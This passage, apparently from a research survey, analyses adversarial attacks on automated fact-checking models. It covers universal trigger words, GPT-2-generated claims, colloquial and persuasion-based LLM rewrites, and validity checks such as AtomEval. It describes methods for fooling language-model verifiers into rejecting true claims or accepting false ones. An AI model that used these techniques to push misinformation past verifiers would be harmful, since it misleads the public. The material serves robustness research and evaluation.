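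One target of the search was SNLI, an inference dataset whose labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) correspond roughly to FEVER's three. The attack adds a single word before the sentence that plays the role of the claim. Adding "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03% for ESIM, and from 90.88% to 0.50% for a model that wasn't used in the search.

### Triggers that change the correct label

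A reader could reasonably judge a true statement to be false once "nobody" is added in front of it. If so, the model's new answer is right and the attack has failed. Atanasova and colleagues had this problem on FEVER, where the search often returned words such as "none", "neither" and "nowhere".

Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words such as "amazing" from their film-review triggers to avoid changing the correct labels, but they describe no similar ban for SNLI. Changed labels can't explain all of their results, because "championship" doesn't negate anything and still pushed all three models' accuracy on entailment pairs below 1%.

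To discourage negations, Atanasova and colleagues added a second term to the search:

$$\arg\min_{w}\ \Big([e_w - e]^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L} \;+\; [o_w - o]^{\top}\nabla_{o}\mathcal{L}'\Big)$$

The first term is the same as before, with $e_w$ as the verifier's embedding of candidate word $w$. The second term uses the embeddings $o$ and $o_w$ from another model, which rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, up to a maximum of 5. That model's loss $\mathcal{L}'$ is low when it rates the original claim and the claim with the trigger as a 5.

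In the toy case, suppose word A is a negation with a second term of $+0.9$, which brings its total to $+0.1$. If word C hardly affects the meaning and has a second term of $+0.1$, its total is $-0.6$, so the search ranks C ahead of A.

According to the paper's abstract, the extra loss comes from an entailment model, but the search uses the similarity model. An entailment model would probably have been a stricter safeguard. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a similarity model may rate them as close even though they contradict each other.

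### Results for each pair of labels

The attack targeted a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on FEVER. The model received the gold evidence for supported and refuted claims, and sentences retrieved by Papelo's system for undecidable ones. The attack therefore tested only the verdict stage. Each trigger was a single word placed in front of the claim.

The table gives the verifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, and the similarity between the claims before and after the attack. The figures are averages over the ten best triggers for each pair of labels.

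| Correct label → target label | F1, no trigger | F1, plain search | F1, with similarity term | Similarity, plain search | Similarity, with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 4.270 | 4.629 |
| Supported → not enough info | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 4.502 | 4.722 |
| Refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 4.738 | 4.814 |
| Refuted → not enough info | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 4.795 | 4.855 |
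| Not enough info → refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 4.378 | 4.894 |
| Not enough info → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 4.832 | 4.800 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 | 4.586 | 4.786 |

The plain search lowered the overall score by 0.264, and more than half of that drop came from turning "supported" into "refuted". The strongest negation trigger lowered the score to 0.014. Of the 18 top triggers (three for each pair of labels), eight were negations. When the search included the similarity term, only one top trigger was a negation, by the paper's count, and the overall drop shrank to 0.103.

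It is unclear how much of the difference between 0.264 and 0.103 comes from triggers that changed a claim's correct label. The similarity term also rules out some words that would have fooled the verifier without changing the label, and nobody relabelled the claims with the triggers in front. The similarity ratings can't settle this either, because they evidently don't fall much when a word that can reverse the label is added. The plain triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" include "none", yet the altered claims still had an average similarity of 4.27.

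With the similarity term, the ten triggers aimed at turning "supported" into "refuted" had a mean F1 of 0.702 but a standard deviation of 0.237, so some must have remained much more effective than others.

### Writing a fluent claim around a trigger

Adding a trigger word to the start of a sentence usually makes it nonsensical, even if its correct label stays the same. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search for triggers that read naturally on their own. Atanasova and colleagues instead had GPT-2 write new claims containing the triggers, much as TMLab had given its generator words to include.

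For each label, the researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model on FEVER claims. Each training example began with one word from the real claim and four random words, followed by the evidence and the claim. This way, GPT-2 could learn to pick the word that best suited the evidence and build a claim around it. For the attack, the researchers gave the model five triggers and a piece of evidence. They discarded any output that contained no trigger, and any that an entailment model trained on SNLI judged to have the wrong label.

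They generated 156 claims with each set of triggers, aiming for 52 of each label, and then annotated the claims by hand.

| Measure | Plain triggers | Triggers found with similarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of intended and annotated labels (macro-F1) | 0.566 | 0.607 |
| Average quality rating | 4.33 | 4.63 |
| Verifier's macro-F1 | 0.534 | 0.635 |
| Claims labelled supported / refuted / not enough info | 39 / 32 / 85 | 67 / 28 / 61 |

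The similarity term helped only slightly in keeping the intended label. If the last row gives the annotators' labels, as it appears to, at least 33 of the claims made without the term and 24 of those made with it had a label that the researchers hadn't intended. All of these had passed the entailment filter. Quality improved mainly among the undecidable claims, whose average rating rose from 3.98 to 4.44. Ratings for supported and refuted claims were about 4.7 or 4.8 with either set of triggers.

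The verifier's scores should be less affected by this problem, assuming they use the annotated labels. Atanasova and colleagues report that the verifier did 38.4% worse on the claims with plain triggers than on ordinary FEVER claims, and 23.8% worse on the others. Their scores imply a drop nearer 27% for the second group. They also tested the verifier on released FEVER 2.0 claims. It scored 0.600 on one of the two kinds of adversarial claim and 0.644 on the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which score is which.

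Given evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean, the verifier misjudged a claim that differed only in leaving out the Mediterranean. In other cases the claim is faulty, as in the claim that Uganda is "against" the region it lies in.

The researchers didn't test claims that GPT-2 wrote without triggers, so some of the fall may come from the oddness of machine-written claims rather than from the triggers.

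### What the triggers share with cue words

Wallace and colleagues compared their SNLI triggers with the words most closely tied to each label in the training data. They ranked the words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in the LMI formula without the weighting for frequency. The triggers ranked very high, and "nobody" came first. The researchers then tried words from the top of the contradiction ranking as triggers, without running the search. "No" reduced the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

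An attacker can find good triggers by counting words in the training data, without access to the model. Gradients may add little even when the attacker can query the model. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, sampled words at random and kept those with the best loss. This reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 11%, while gradient search reduced it to 9%. But the words they found were mostly insults, so this attack could also change the correct label.

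Atanasova and colleagues didn't compare their triggers with word counts from FEVER, but the many negations among them fit the giveaway phrases that Schuster and colleagues had found in refuted claims. The direction of the errors fits too. If the verifier were responding to the reversed meaning, adding a negation should often turn a refuted claim into a supported one. The search could have used negations this way, but its best triggers lowered the score only from 0.846 to 0.749. This suggests that the verifier relies more on an association between negation and the refuted label than on what is being negated, although a word added to the front of a sentence isn't a normal negation.

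One of the generated claims, that Kamala Harris did not win an election, doesn't fit this explanation. According to the evidence she did win, so the correct label is "refuted". A verifier that always linked "not" with refutation would have labelled the claim correctly, but RoBERTa got it wrong.

In both experiments, triggers were least effective at making a model accept a claim. On SNLI, they lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by an average of only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment partly from how many words the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for each new pair.

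Triggers are worst at making a verifier accept a false claim, which limits their use for spreading falsehoods. The survey by Liu and colleagues likewise describes the attack as particularly effective at moving verdicts away from "supported", so it would be better suited to making true claims look false.

### Transfer to larger models

The SNLI triggers worked on a model that Wallace and colleagues hadn't used in the search, but that model had learned from the same data and so probably from the same cue words. A large language model that judges claims from a prompt may never have trained on FEVER. Recent evidence on such models is mixed and comes from tasks other than fact verification.

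Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, reran the 2019 search on Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no examples, the triggers lowered accuracy by at most 3 points on any of five tasks, and by only 1 point on RTE, an inference task. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) reports drops of 7 to 21 points for the same method, model and tasks, including 15 on RTE. How well the 2019 search works seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

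Soor and colleagues' method searches over blends of many words before settling on specific ones. A four-token sequence found this way lowered Qwen2's accuracy on RTE by about 6 points. It also lowered the accuracy of two other small models, Phi-1.5 by 14 points and TinyLlama by 9. But Phi-1.5 lost exactly the same amount with three different sequences, which suggests that it had started giving nearly every sentence pair the same answer. Before the attack, it was right only 57% of the time on this task, which has two possible answers.

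Triggers have transferred unreliably between larger models in at least one other setting. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied triggers meant to overcome safety training in 13 open models, and found that they didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of one model.

An attacker may not need transfer between models if the target answers queries quickly. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, attacked Jev, a commercial language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Without access to gradients, their search made small random edits to a short added text and kept the versions that changed the probabilities most. One text per dataset reversed Jev's answers on 43% of documents the search hadn't seen. A text found on one dataset reversed 90% to 100% of answers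 on five others, even though they asked different questions.

These questions were mostly about a document's subject, such as whether a news story concerned sport. The researchers banned words that name the subject, to try to keep the correct answer from changing. That would not be enough for claim verification, because "nobody" or "never" can reverse a claim's label without naming its subject.

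## Colloquial, paraphrased and persuasive rewrites of the same claim

A rewrite can mislead a verification system without trigger words or new facts. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) restated FEVER claims as someone might say them in conversation. For example, the claim that *Kung Fu Panda* was released in 2006 became a question about whether the listener had seen the film, followed by a remark that it came out in 2006. One widely used page search's recall fell from 90.0% to 72.2% on the restated claims.

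To produce these claims, the researchers trained BART, a text-generating model, to turn Wikipedia sentences into chatty replies, using conversations in which one speaker draws on such sentences. They then gave it FEVER claims and generated several hundred candidates for each. A candidate had to differ from the original claim, keep at least some of its names and pass a check by an inference model. Only 6.3% met all three conditions. From these, the researchers kept up to three per claim that a classifier could not easily distinguish from real conversation.

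The inference check required the original claim to imply the new one, but the new claim only had to avoid contradicting the original, so it could say less. That is safe for supported claims, because anything a true claim implies is also true. But a rewrite of a refuted claim could be true, for instance if it left out a false date. Three people checked the supported and refuted claims in the test set by hand, which should have caught most of these cases, but they didn't check the 410,000 training claims.

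### How filler words lead a search astray

WikiAPI, the search that did so badly, matches words in the claim with Wikipedia pages. Some of those pages have very ordinary words as titles, so fillers brought up the band Yes and the novel *There There*. "It", "I" and "You" were also among the pages returned most often. Conversational style can therefore cause errors before the verdict model reads anything, because a word-matching search looks up a "yeah" that the verdict model could learn to disregard.

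Kim and colleagues also tested Dense Passage Retrieval, which represents claims and passages as lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are similar to the claim's. Training can teach such a system to ignore fillers. Its recall fell only from 84.0% on ordinary claims to 79.6% on colloquial ones. It was worse than WikiAPI on the ordinary claims but better on the colloquial ones.

The next table shows how this affected verdicts. CorefBERT is a version of BERT with extra training to work out what words such as "it" refer to.

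| Evidence from | Verdict model | Accuracy, FEVER claims (%) | Accuracy, colloquial (%) | FEVER score, FEVER claims (%) | FEVER score, colloquial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | BERT | 69.7 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Gold evidence | CorefBERT | 77.5 | 67.7 | – | – |
| WikiAPI | BERT | 67.5 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 43.6 |
| WikiAPI | CorefBERT | 73.8 | 60.9 | 69.5 | 52.4 |
| Dense retrieval | BERT | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 41.5 |
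| Dense retrieval | CorefBERT | 61.1 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 55.4 |

Kim and colleagues call document retrieval the weakest spot in the system. FEVER scores with WikiAPI fell by 17 to 19 points, which fits that description. Label accuracy fits it less well, because it fell by 10 to 12 points even with gold evidence and only two or three points more with WikiAPI.

Wrong labels might explain the drop in performance with gold evidence. Unfamiliar style can't, because the researchers had retrained the systems on colloquial claims. When people labelled a sample of the generated claims, they agreed with the intended label 82% of the time, compared with 96% for FEVER claims. That gap is larger than either model's drop. The hand-checked test claims probably have fewer wrong labels than the sample, but the models had learned from unchecked claims. The finding about retrieval is more reliable, because wrong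 labels don't explain why a search returns pages about bands and novels.

### Turning informal claims back into formal ones

In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) took informal claims from DialFact, a dataset of conversations, and made them more formal in stages. Expanding contractions and restoring punctuation and capital letters changed retrieval scores by less than a point and had almost no effect on verdicts. Replacing pronouns with the names they stood for helped more, raising the share of gold evidence found among the first 180 passages from 73.9% to 76.5%.

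But the full system's macro-F1 then fell from 22.6 to 20.7. Liu and colleagues also warn that better retrieval doesn't guarantee better verdicts. One likely reason in this case is that replacing a pronoun with the wrong name changes the claim. Park and Zubiaga therefore added a gate that accepts a rewrite only if an inference model and a similarity measure rate it as consistent with the original claim and the conversation. With the gate, macro-F1 rose to 23.2, only 0.6 points above the score for untouched claims. All these scores are very low because the verifier received just one retrieved passage per claim. With gold evidence, the gate looked more useful, raising macro-F1 from 61.1 to 62.9.

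Kim and colleagues' filters kept names in the claims, so the retrieval losses they found come mostly from words added in conversational phrasing. Park and Zubiaga left filler words alone and dealt with names omitted in conversation. Spelling and punctuation seem to matter very little.

### Rewriting claims with persuasion techniques

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to make claims more persuasive. The model rewrote every claim once with each of 23 propaganda techniques from a published list, including slogans, appeals to authority and obfuscation (deliberate vagueness). The researchers instructed it to keep the facts unchanged and stay within 20% of the original length.

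An annotator then read 30 rewrites per technique alongside the gold evidence, without seeing the original claims, and labelled each one true, false or undecidable. The researchers dropped eight techniques for which 80% or fewer of the rewrites kept their label. Appeals to fear had the lowest share of rewrites that kept their label, at 7%.

The attack used only FEVER's supported and refuted claims, and the verifiers had to label each one true or false. Given gold evidence, a fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled 94.3% of the original claims correctly. Its accuracy was 91.2% on plain paraphrases and 76.4% on rewrites that used a randomly chosen technique. When the researchers picked the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

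The table compares RoBERTa with two larger fine-tuned models on FEVER. The figures are macro-F1 scores with gold evidence. RoBERTa's macro-F1 is close to its accuracy.

| Rewrite | RoBERTa | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Translation into another language and back | 92.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Plain paraphrase | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Informal style | 90.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
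| Synonyms | 84.4 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Persuasion, worst of 15 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |

Llama and Mistral lost fewer points than RoBERTa when the rewriting technique was chosen at random, but only because they started lower. On FEVEROUS, which has longer claims and more evidence per claim, Llama scored 76.5 and Mistral 76.4, ahead of RoBERTa's 72.2. The worst rewrites lowered Llama's score to 33.4 and the other two models' scores to about 20. A larger model therefore gave some protection on FEVEROUS but none on the other dataset.

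Informal style lowered these verifiers' scores by only two to four points, far less than the 10 to 12 that Kim and colleagues measured with gold evidence. Qwen probably preserved the claims' content better than the older BART did, and choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) also found that changing style alone hardly affected accuracy.

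Shortcuts in FEVER's training data are unlikely to be the main reason that persuasion works. Leite and colleagues also prompted Llama to judge the claims without training it on FEVER. Its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.1% under a random persuasion technique, while the fine-tuned version fell from 90.3% to 76.1%. The prompted version had no FEVER labels to learn giveaway phrases from, unless it had seen the dataset in pretraining. The effect also doesn't depend on Qwen's writing, since rewrites by Llama hurt RoBERTa almost exactly as much on FEVEROUS.

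### True claims rejected and false claims accepted

A verifier's accuracy can fall because it accepts more false claims or because it rejects more true ones. The next table gives the attack success rate for each kind of error against a RoBERTa verifier on the FEVER dataset.

| Error | Claim only (%) | With gold evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, random technique | 30.6 | 7.0 |
| True claims rejected, random technique | 21.7 | 39.2 |
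| False claims accepted, worst of 15 | 99.6 | 75.9 |
| True claims rejected, worst of 15 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

A randomly chosen technique does little to help a false claim pass if the verifier has good evidence. It mostly harms verdicts on true claims, much as trigger words were better at changing verdicts from "supported" than to it.

Giving the verifier evidence makes it more likely to reject persuasive claims, whether they are true or false. One probable reason is that persuasive wording adds details that the evidence doesn't cover. For example, gold evidence might confirm that a song reached number one, but not that everyone celebrated it. A verifier that can't answer "not enough info" may then reject the whole claim.

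Whether that is a mistake depends on the labelling convention. Leite and colleagues had their annotator judge only the central fact, so adding rhetoric usually didn't change the label. In FEVER 2.0, Hidey's team instead labelled claims undecidable after adding unverifiable phrases to them. Under that convention, neither of the verifier's two possible answers would be correct for some of the rejected claims.

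### Why vague wording harms retrieval and the verdict together

The techniques differ greatly in how often they get false claims accepted. The next table gives the rate at which RoBERTa accepts false claims when given gold evidence, and the drop in recall among the first five retrieved pages on FEVER. BM25 searches by matching words, and Contriever by comparing dense vectors.

| Technique | False claims accepted, FEVER (%) | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS (%) | Recall lost, BM25 (points) | Recall lost, Contriever (points) |
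|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 38 | 15 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Repetition | 25 | 10 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Appeal to values | 11 | 4 | 27.1 | 11.6 |
| Flag waving | 10 | 6 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Slogan | 7 | 18 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Red herring | 1 | 1 | 14.2 | 2.7 |

Obfuscation does the most harm in every column except one. For example, a false claim in FEVEROUS is that Malaysian plover eggs take 50 days to incubate, but according to the evidence they take about 30. The obfuscated version replaces the bird's name with "the species" and 50 days with roughly a month and a half. Removing specific names and figures weakens both stages of verification, because the search has little information to identify the right page and the verdict model has a less obvious contradiction to detect.

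Repetition mostly adds words already in the claim, so a search still finds the relevant page, but it may draw the verdict model's attention away from the false part. Red herrings add about ten tokens on average but rarely get a false claim accepted, while obfuscation barely changes the length. Extra length therefore doesn't explain why models accept false claims.

The difference between the two searches also fits Kim and colleagues' results. Red herrings, which add material, lowered Contriever's recall by under 3 points and BM25's by 14. Obfuscation still lowered Contriever's recall by 42 points. Dense retrieval can learn to ignore extra words, but it can't easily fill in a name that obfuscation has removed.

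Vague rewrites also have the most doubtful validity. When Cen and colleagues had Mistral-7B remove or weaken details in false claims, 78.40% of the rewrites changed one verifier's verdict, but only 0.27% did so while still making the original false claim. The annotator for Leite and colleagues, however, accepted 28 of 30 obfuscated claims. The two checks used different criteria, and a rewrite can keep the label "false" without still making the original claim. For example, a claim about a month and a half still conflicts with evidence of 30 days, although it no longer says 50 days or names the bird.

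### Picking the worst of fifteen rewrites

The accuracy of 16.4% describes an attacker who can query the verifier, knows the right label and submits whichever of 15 rewrites does the most damage. Part of the collapse comes simply from having so many attempts. If technique $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{15}(1-p_j)$$

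With the published rates for each technique on FEVER, this formula predicts that at least one rewrite will get a false claim accepted about 74% of the time, even though a randomly chosen technique succeeds only 7% of the time. Leite and colleagues report 75.9%, but that is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 16.4%. Half of the test claims were false and the verifier rejected essentially every true one, so it must have judged about a third of the false claims correctly, which implies a success rate nearer two thirds. At either rate, the attack doesn't need a technique that works on most claims.

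Each claim had only one plain paraphrase. If each new paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, at least one of 15 would cause an error for 54% of claims. The fair comparison is therefore between the accuracies measured with one rewrite per claim, 91.2% and 76.4%.

The more rewrites a claim has, the more likely it is that at least one is defective. Suppose that each rewrite independently has a 10% chance of losing the claim's original label. The chance that all 15 rewrites of a claim keep the label is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, so about 79% of claims would have at least one defective rewrite.

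Among the 450 checked rewrites from the 15 retained techniques, 90.22% kept their label, 1.56% had the opposite label and 8.22% were undecidable. The share of defective rewrites, meaning those with a reversed or undecidable label, ranged from 3% for repetition to 17% for name-calling. If defects occurred independently across techniques, 79% of claims rewritten with all 15 would have at least one defective rewrite, and 21% would have at least one with a reversed label. Defects probably cluster on claims that are hard to rephrase, which would lower these figures. If the same claims went wrong every time, the 79% could fall to 17%, the rate for name-calling alone.

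Choosing the rewrite that the verifier handles worst favours defective rewrites. A sensible answer counts as an error if the rewrite has changed the claim's correct label, and an undecidable rewrite has no correct answer. A mistake in the original dataset can also look like a successful attack. In one published example, the dataset labels as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but according to the listed evidence it is her fourth studio album and third major-label record. The verifier changed its answer to "true", the correct label, after a patriotic rewrite.

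Defective rewrites can't explain the whole loss of accuracy, though. A randomly chosen technique lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 17.9 points, and about 10% of rewrites were defective. Even if every defective rewrite turned a correct answer into an apparent error, sound rewrites would still account for about 8 points of the loss (give or take 3 for sampling error), more than the 3 points lost to plain paraphrases. The same calculation can't be done for the worst-case figure, because Leite and colleagues checked a random sample of rewrites instead of the ones the attack selected.

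Thirty rewrites per technique is also a small sample. If 27 of them keep their label, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%, so some retained techniques may fall below the 80% cutoff. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger check, in which a language model judged rewrites of 191,817 claims. The model judged that 97.2% of authoritative rewrites and 94.4% of emotional ones still made the same assertion, but only 80.8% of those that appealed to consensus did. Saying that most people accept something can easily turn a claim about a fact into a claim about opinion. Leite and colleagues' annotator accepted 27 of 30 appeals to authority and 27 of 30 appeals to popularity.

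Researchers had already run into this problem in other language tasks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied an attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. When they required closer synonyms, rewritten sentences more similar to the originals, and no new grammatical errors, the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The stricter requirements probably excluded some valid rewrites too, so the drop overstates how many of the original successes were invalid.

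Human labels are a more direct measure. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants gave the intended label to 88.78% of original texts but 71.86% of altered texts from nine attacks. Having people label a few hundred of the persuasion attack's selected rewrites would show how much of the fall to 16.4% came from real mistakes by the verifier.

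## How many successful attacks keep the claim's meaning

Leite's team checked a random sample of persuasive rewrites, whether or not they had fooled the verifier. In *AtomEval*, Cen and colleagues checked the rewrites that had fooled a verifier. Their published counts add up to 2,644 such rewrites, of which only 642 (about 24%) still made the original claim. Potency scores also account for invalid claims, but they apply one rate to an attacker's whole submission, while AtomEval judges each rewrite separately.

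### Testing whether the original falsehood survives

AtomEval first splits the original claim into atoms, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. Each atom has a subject, a relation, an object and sometimes modifiers, such as dates, quantities or negations. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 hand-annotated claims and rewrites, does the splitting. A second model, trained for natural language inference, predicts whether the rewritten claim implies each atom. Additional rules check dates, quantities and words such as "only".

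Let $A(C)$ be the atoms of the original claim $C$, and $C'$ the rewrite. The validity gate is

$$H(C,C') = \prod_{a \in A(C)} \mathbb{1}\left[C' \text{ preserves } a\right]$$

This equals 1 if every atom survives and 0 if any is missing. The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) then counts only rewrites that pass the gate and fool the verifier:

$$\text{VASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V(C'_i,E_i) \neq y_i\right]\cdot H(C_i,C'_i)$$

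As before, $N$ counts the claims that the verifier judged correctly before the attack. A rewrite can add new material without failing the gate.

One refuted claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, when according to the evidence it is a 2007 film. The claim has one atom, with the film as subject, "is" as relation, "an American film" as object and "made in 2010" as modifier. GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim to say insiders had revealed that the film was an American production made in 2010. This rewrite keeps the whole atom, so $H=1$. Mistral-7B's rewrite gives the year as 2007 and adds that some insiders put the filming in 2005. It drops the false date, so $H=0$. If these were the only two rewrites in a test and both fooled the verifier, the ordinary success rate would be 100% and the VASR 50%.

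Even the valid example is debatable. Strictly, GPT-4.1's version is a claim about what insiders reported, and the evidence doesn't mention any reports. But the version also adds that the film was "in fact" made in 2010, which most readers would probably take as an endorsement. The model that makes this judgement for AtomEval was trained partly on FEVER, so it may share some weaknesses with the verifiers under attack.

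### Success rates before and after the check

The researchers took 400 refuted FEVER claims and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, with access to the evidence, rewrite each one in five ways. The five methods were adding an unverifiable detail, using colloquial wording, making the claim more complex in the style of Hidey's team, mixing in facts from the evidence as GEM did, and leaving out information. The targets were two verifiers fine-tuned on FEVER, one based on BERT and the other on Gemma-7B.

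The table gives ordinary and validity-aware success rates as percentages of the claims each model had classified correctly, 331 for BERT and 375 for Gemma.

| Rewrite | Generator | BERT, ordinary | BERT, valid only | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Added detail | Mistral-7B | 39.0 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 6.7 |
| Colloquial | GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
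| Colloquial | Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 9.7 | 40.5 | 4.8 |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 57.1 | 51.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Complex | Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 15.1 | 68.3 | 8.8 |
| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Mixed facts | Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 14.2 | 37.1 | 4.3 |
| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 25.1 | 1.5 | 41.1 | 2.1 |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 0.3 |

Of the 294 omissions by Mistral that fooled Gemma, only one kept the original falsehood, for a VASR of 0.27%. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites fooled BERT on 189 claims, and 171 of those rewrites kept the claim's meaning, for a VASR of 51.66%.

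The check also changes which attacker looks stronger. Mistral has a higher ordinary rate than GPT-4.1 in all ten comparisons, but a higher valid rate in only five. Its apparent advantage came largely from attacks that changed the claims' meaning.

Gemma also looks more robust when only attacks that keep the claim's meaning are counted. Its worst ordinary attack success rate is 78.4%, but no attack had a valid rate above 8.8% against it. The 51.66% valid rate is specific to BERT, a much older and smaller model. The same kind of rewrite by the same generator had a valid rate of only 7.5% against Gemma.

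### How a rewrite loses the claim

AtomEval labels two main kinds of failure. In scope loss, a rewrite deletes, weakens or generalises something that mattered to the claim's truth. In evidence drift, it replaces the false statement with one that the evidence supports. A rewrite can have both. Among the 2,002 invalid rewrites that fooled a verifier, about 93% had scope loss and 60% had evidence drift.

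Two rewrites of the false claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk changed its meaning in different ways. Asked to omit information, GPT-4.1 wrote that *Danger UXB* is a television series. This is true, so a verifier that changes its answer to "supported" is correct, but the ordinary success rate counts the change as a successful attack. Mistral wrote a general remark about devices for dealing with explosives and television settings. The remark doesn't name the series, and no evidence about *Danger UXB* could verify or refute it.

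In GPT-4.1's complex version, *Danger UXB* shares its name with a television series but is a type of desk introduced in the late twentieth century. The rewrite adds details but still falsely calls it a desk. Of the 171 valid complex rewrites that fooled BERT, 123 contain unsupported additions. The verifier's errors on these rewrites still count, because a claim with one refuted part is refuted even if the evidence can't settle the rest.

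### Why similarity and fluency filters miss the difference

Researchers often try to exclude bad rewrites by accepting only rewrites that are similar to the original claim or read fluently. Similarity models compare the overall content of two sentences, so changing a year may hardly affect the score. A valid rewrite that keeps the falsehood but adds a clause can score lower than one that changes the year.

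Among GPT-4.1's successful attacks on BERT, omissions had an average similarity of 0.840 to the original claims, and complex rewrites 0.803. But only 6% of the omissions were valid, compared with 90% of the complex rewrites. A stricter similarity threshold would therefore tend to remove the complex rewrites first.

Fluency is also a poor guide to whether a rewrite keeps the claim's meaning, since a fluent rewrite can make a different claim. One common measure of fluency is perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Complex rewrites that fooled BERT had an average perplexity of 35.29 when Mistral wrote them and 38.61 when GPT-4.1 did. By this measure Mistral's were slightly more fluent, but only 17% of them were valid.

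Annotators found a similar problem in a contest described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six teams altered texts to fool several classifiers, including a RoBERTa model that classified FEVER claims. For that model, annotators checked 100 successful attacks from each team.

| Team | Attacks that fooled the model (%) | Automatic similarity score | Successful attacks that kept the meaning (%) |
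|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 50 | 0.89 | 99 |
| MMU_NLP | 68 | 0.78 | 96 |
| TurQUaz | 100 | 0.75 | 62 |
| Palöri | 100 | 0.68 | 14 |
| OpenFact | 100 | 0.82 | 11 |
| TextTrojaners | 100 | 0.84 | 7 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners led the contest's overall automatic ranking, but most of their checked attacks changed the claim's meaning. An estimated 65% of MMU_NLP's attacks fooled the model and kept the meaning, compared with 11% of OpenFact's and 7% of TextTrojaners'. Each estimate is the percentage of attacks that fooled the model multiplied by the percentage of checked attacks that kept the meaning.

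The leading teams replaced whole words, which often changed a date or place. SINAI swapped letters for lookalike characters, and MMU_NLP also relied on character changes, so a reader would still see the same claim. Each text in this dataset joined a claim to its evidence, so the edits weren't limited to claims. The first two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 96% and 11%.

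Morris and colleagues warn that people asked to rate similarity may make the same error, calling two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". Two synonym attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

An attack can also check meaning while it searches for rewrites. Without this check, *DECEIVE-AFC* changed the verdict on 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% counted as valid successes. With it, the figures were 42.1% and 36.6%. The 36.6% isn't comparable with a VASR because the final test, which included human review of doubtful cases, required only that a rewrite not contradict the original. A rewrite that simply dropped a false date could therefore pass.

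### How far to trust the validity check

Human reviewers agreed with AtomEval's gate on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. The gate wrongly accepted roughly 40 invalid rewrites and wrongly rejected about 10 valid ones. If that pattern is typical, the validity-aware rates are more likely to be too high than too low. The omission result would hold even with a much higher error rate. If the gate had wrongly rejected one in ten of Mistral's successful omissions, their valid rate against Gemma would still be only about 8%.

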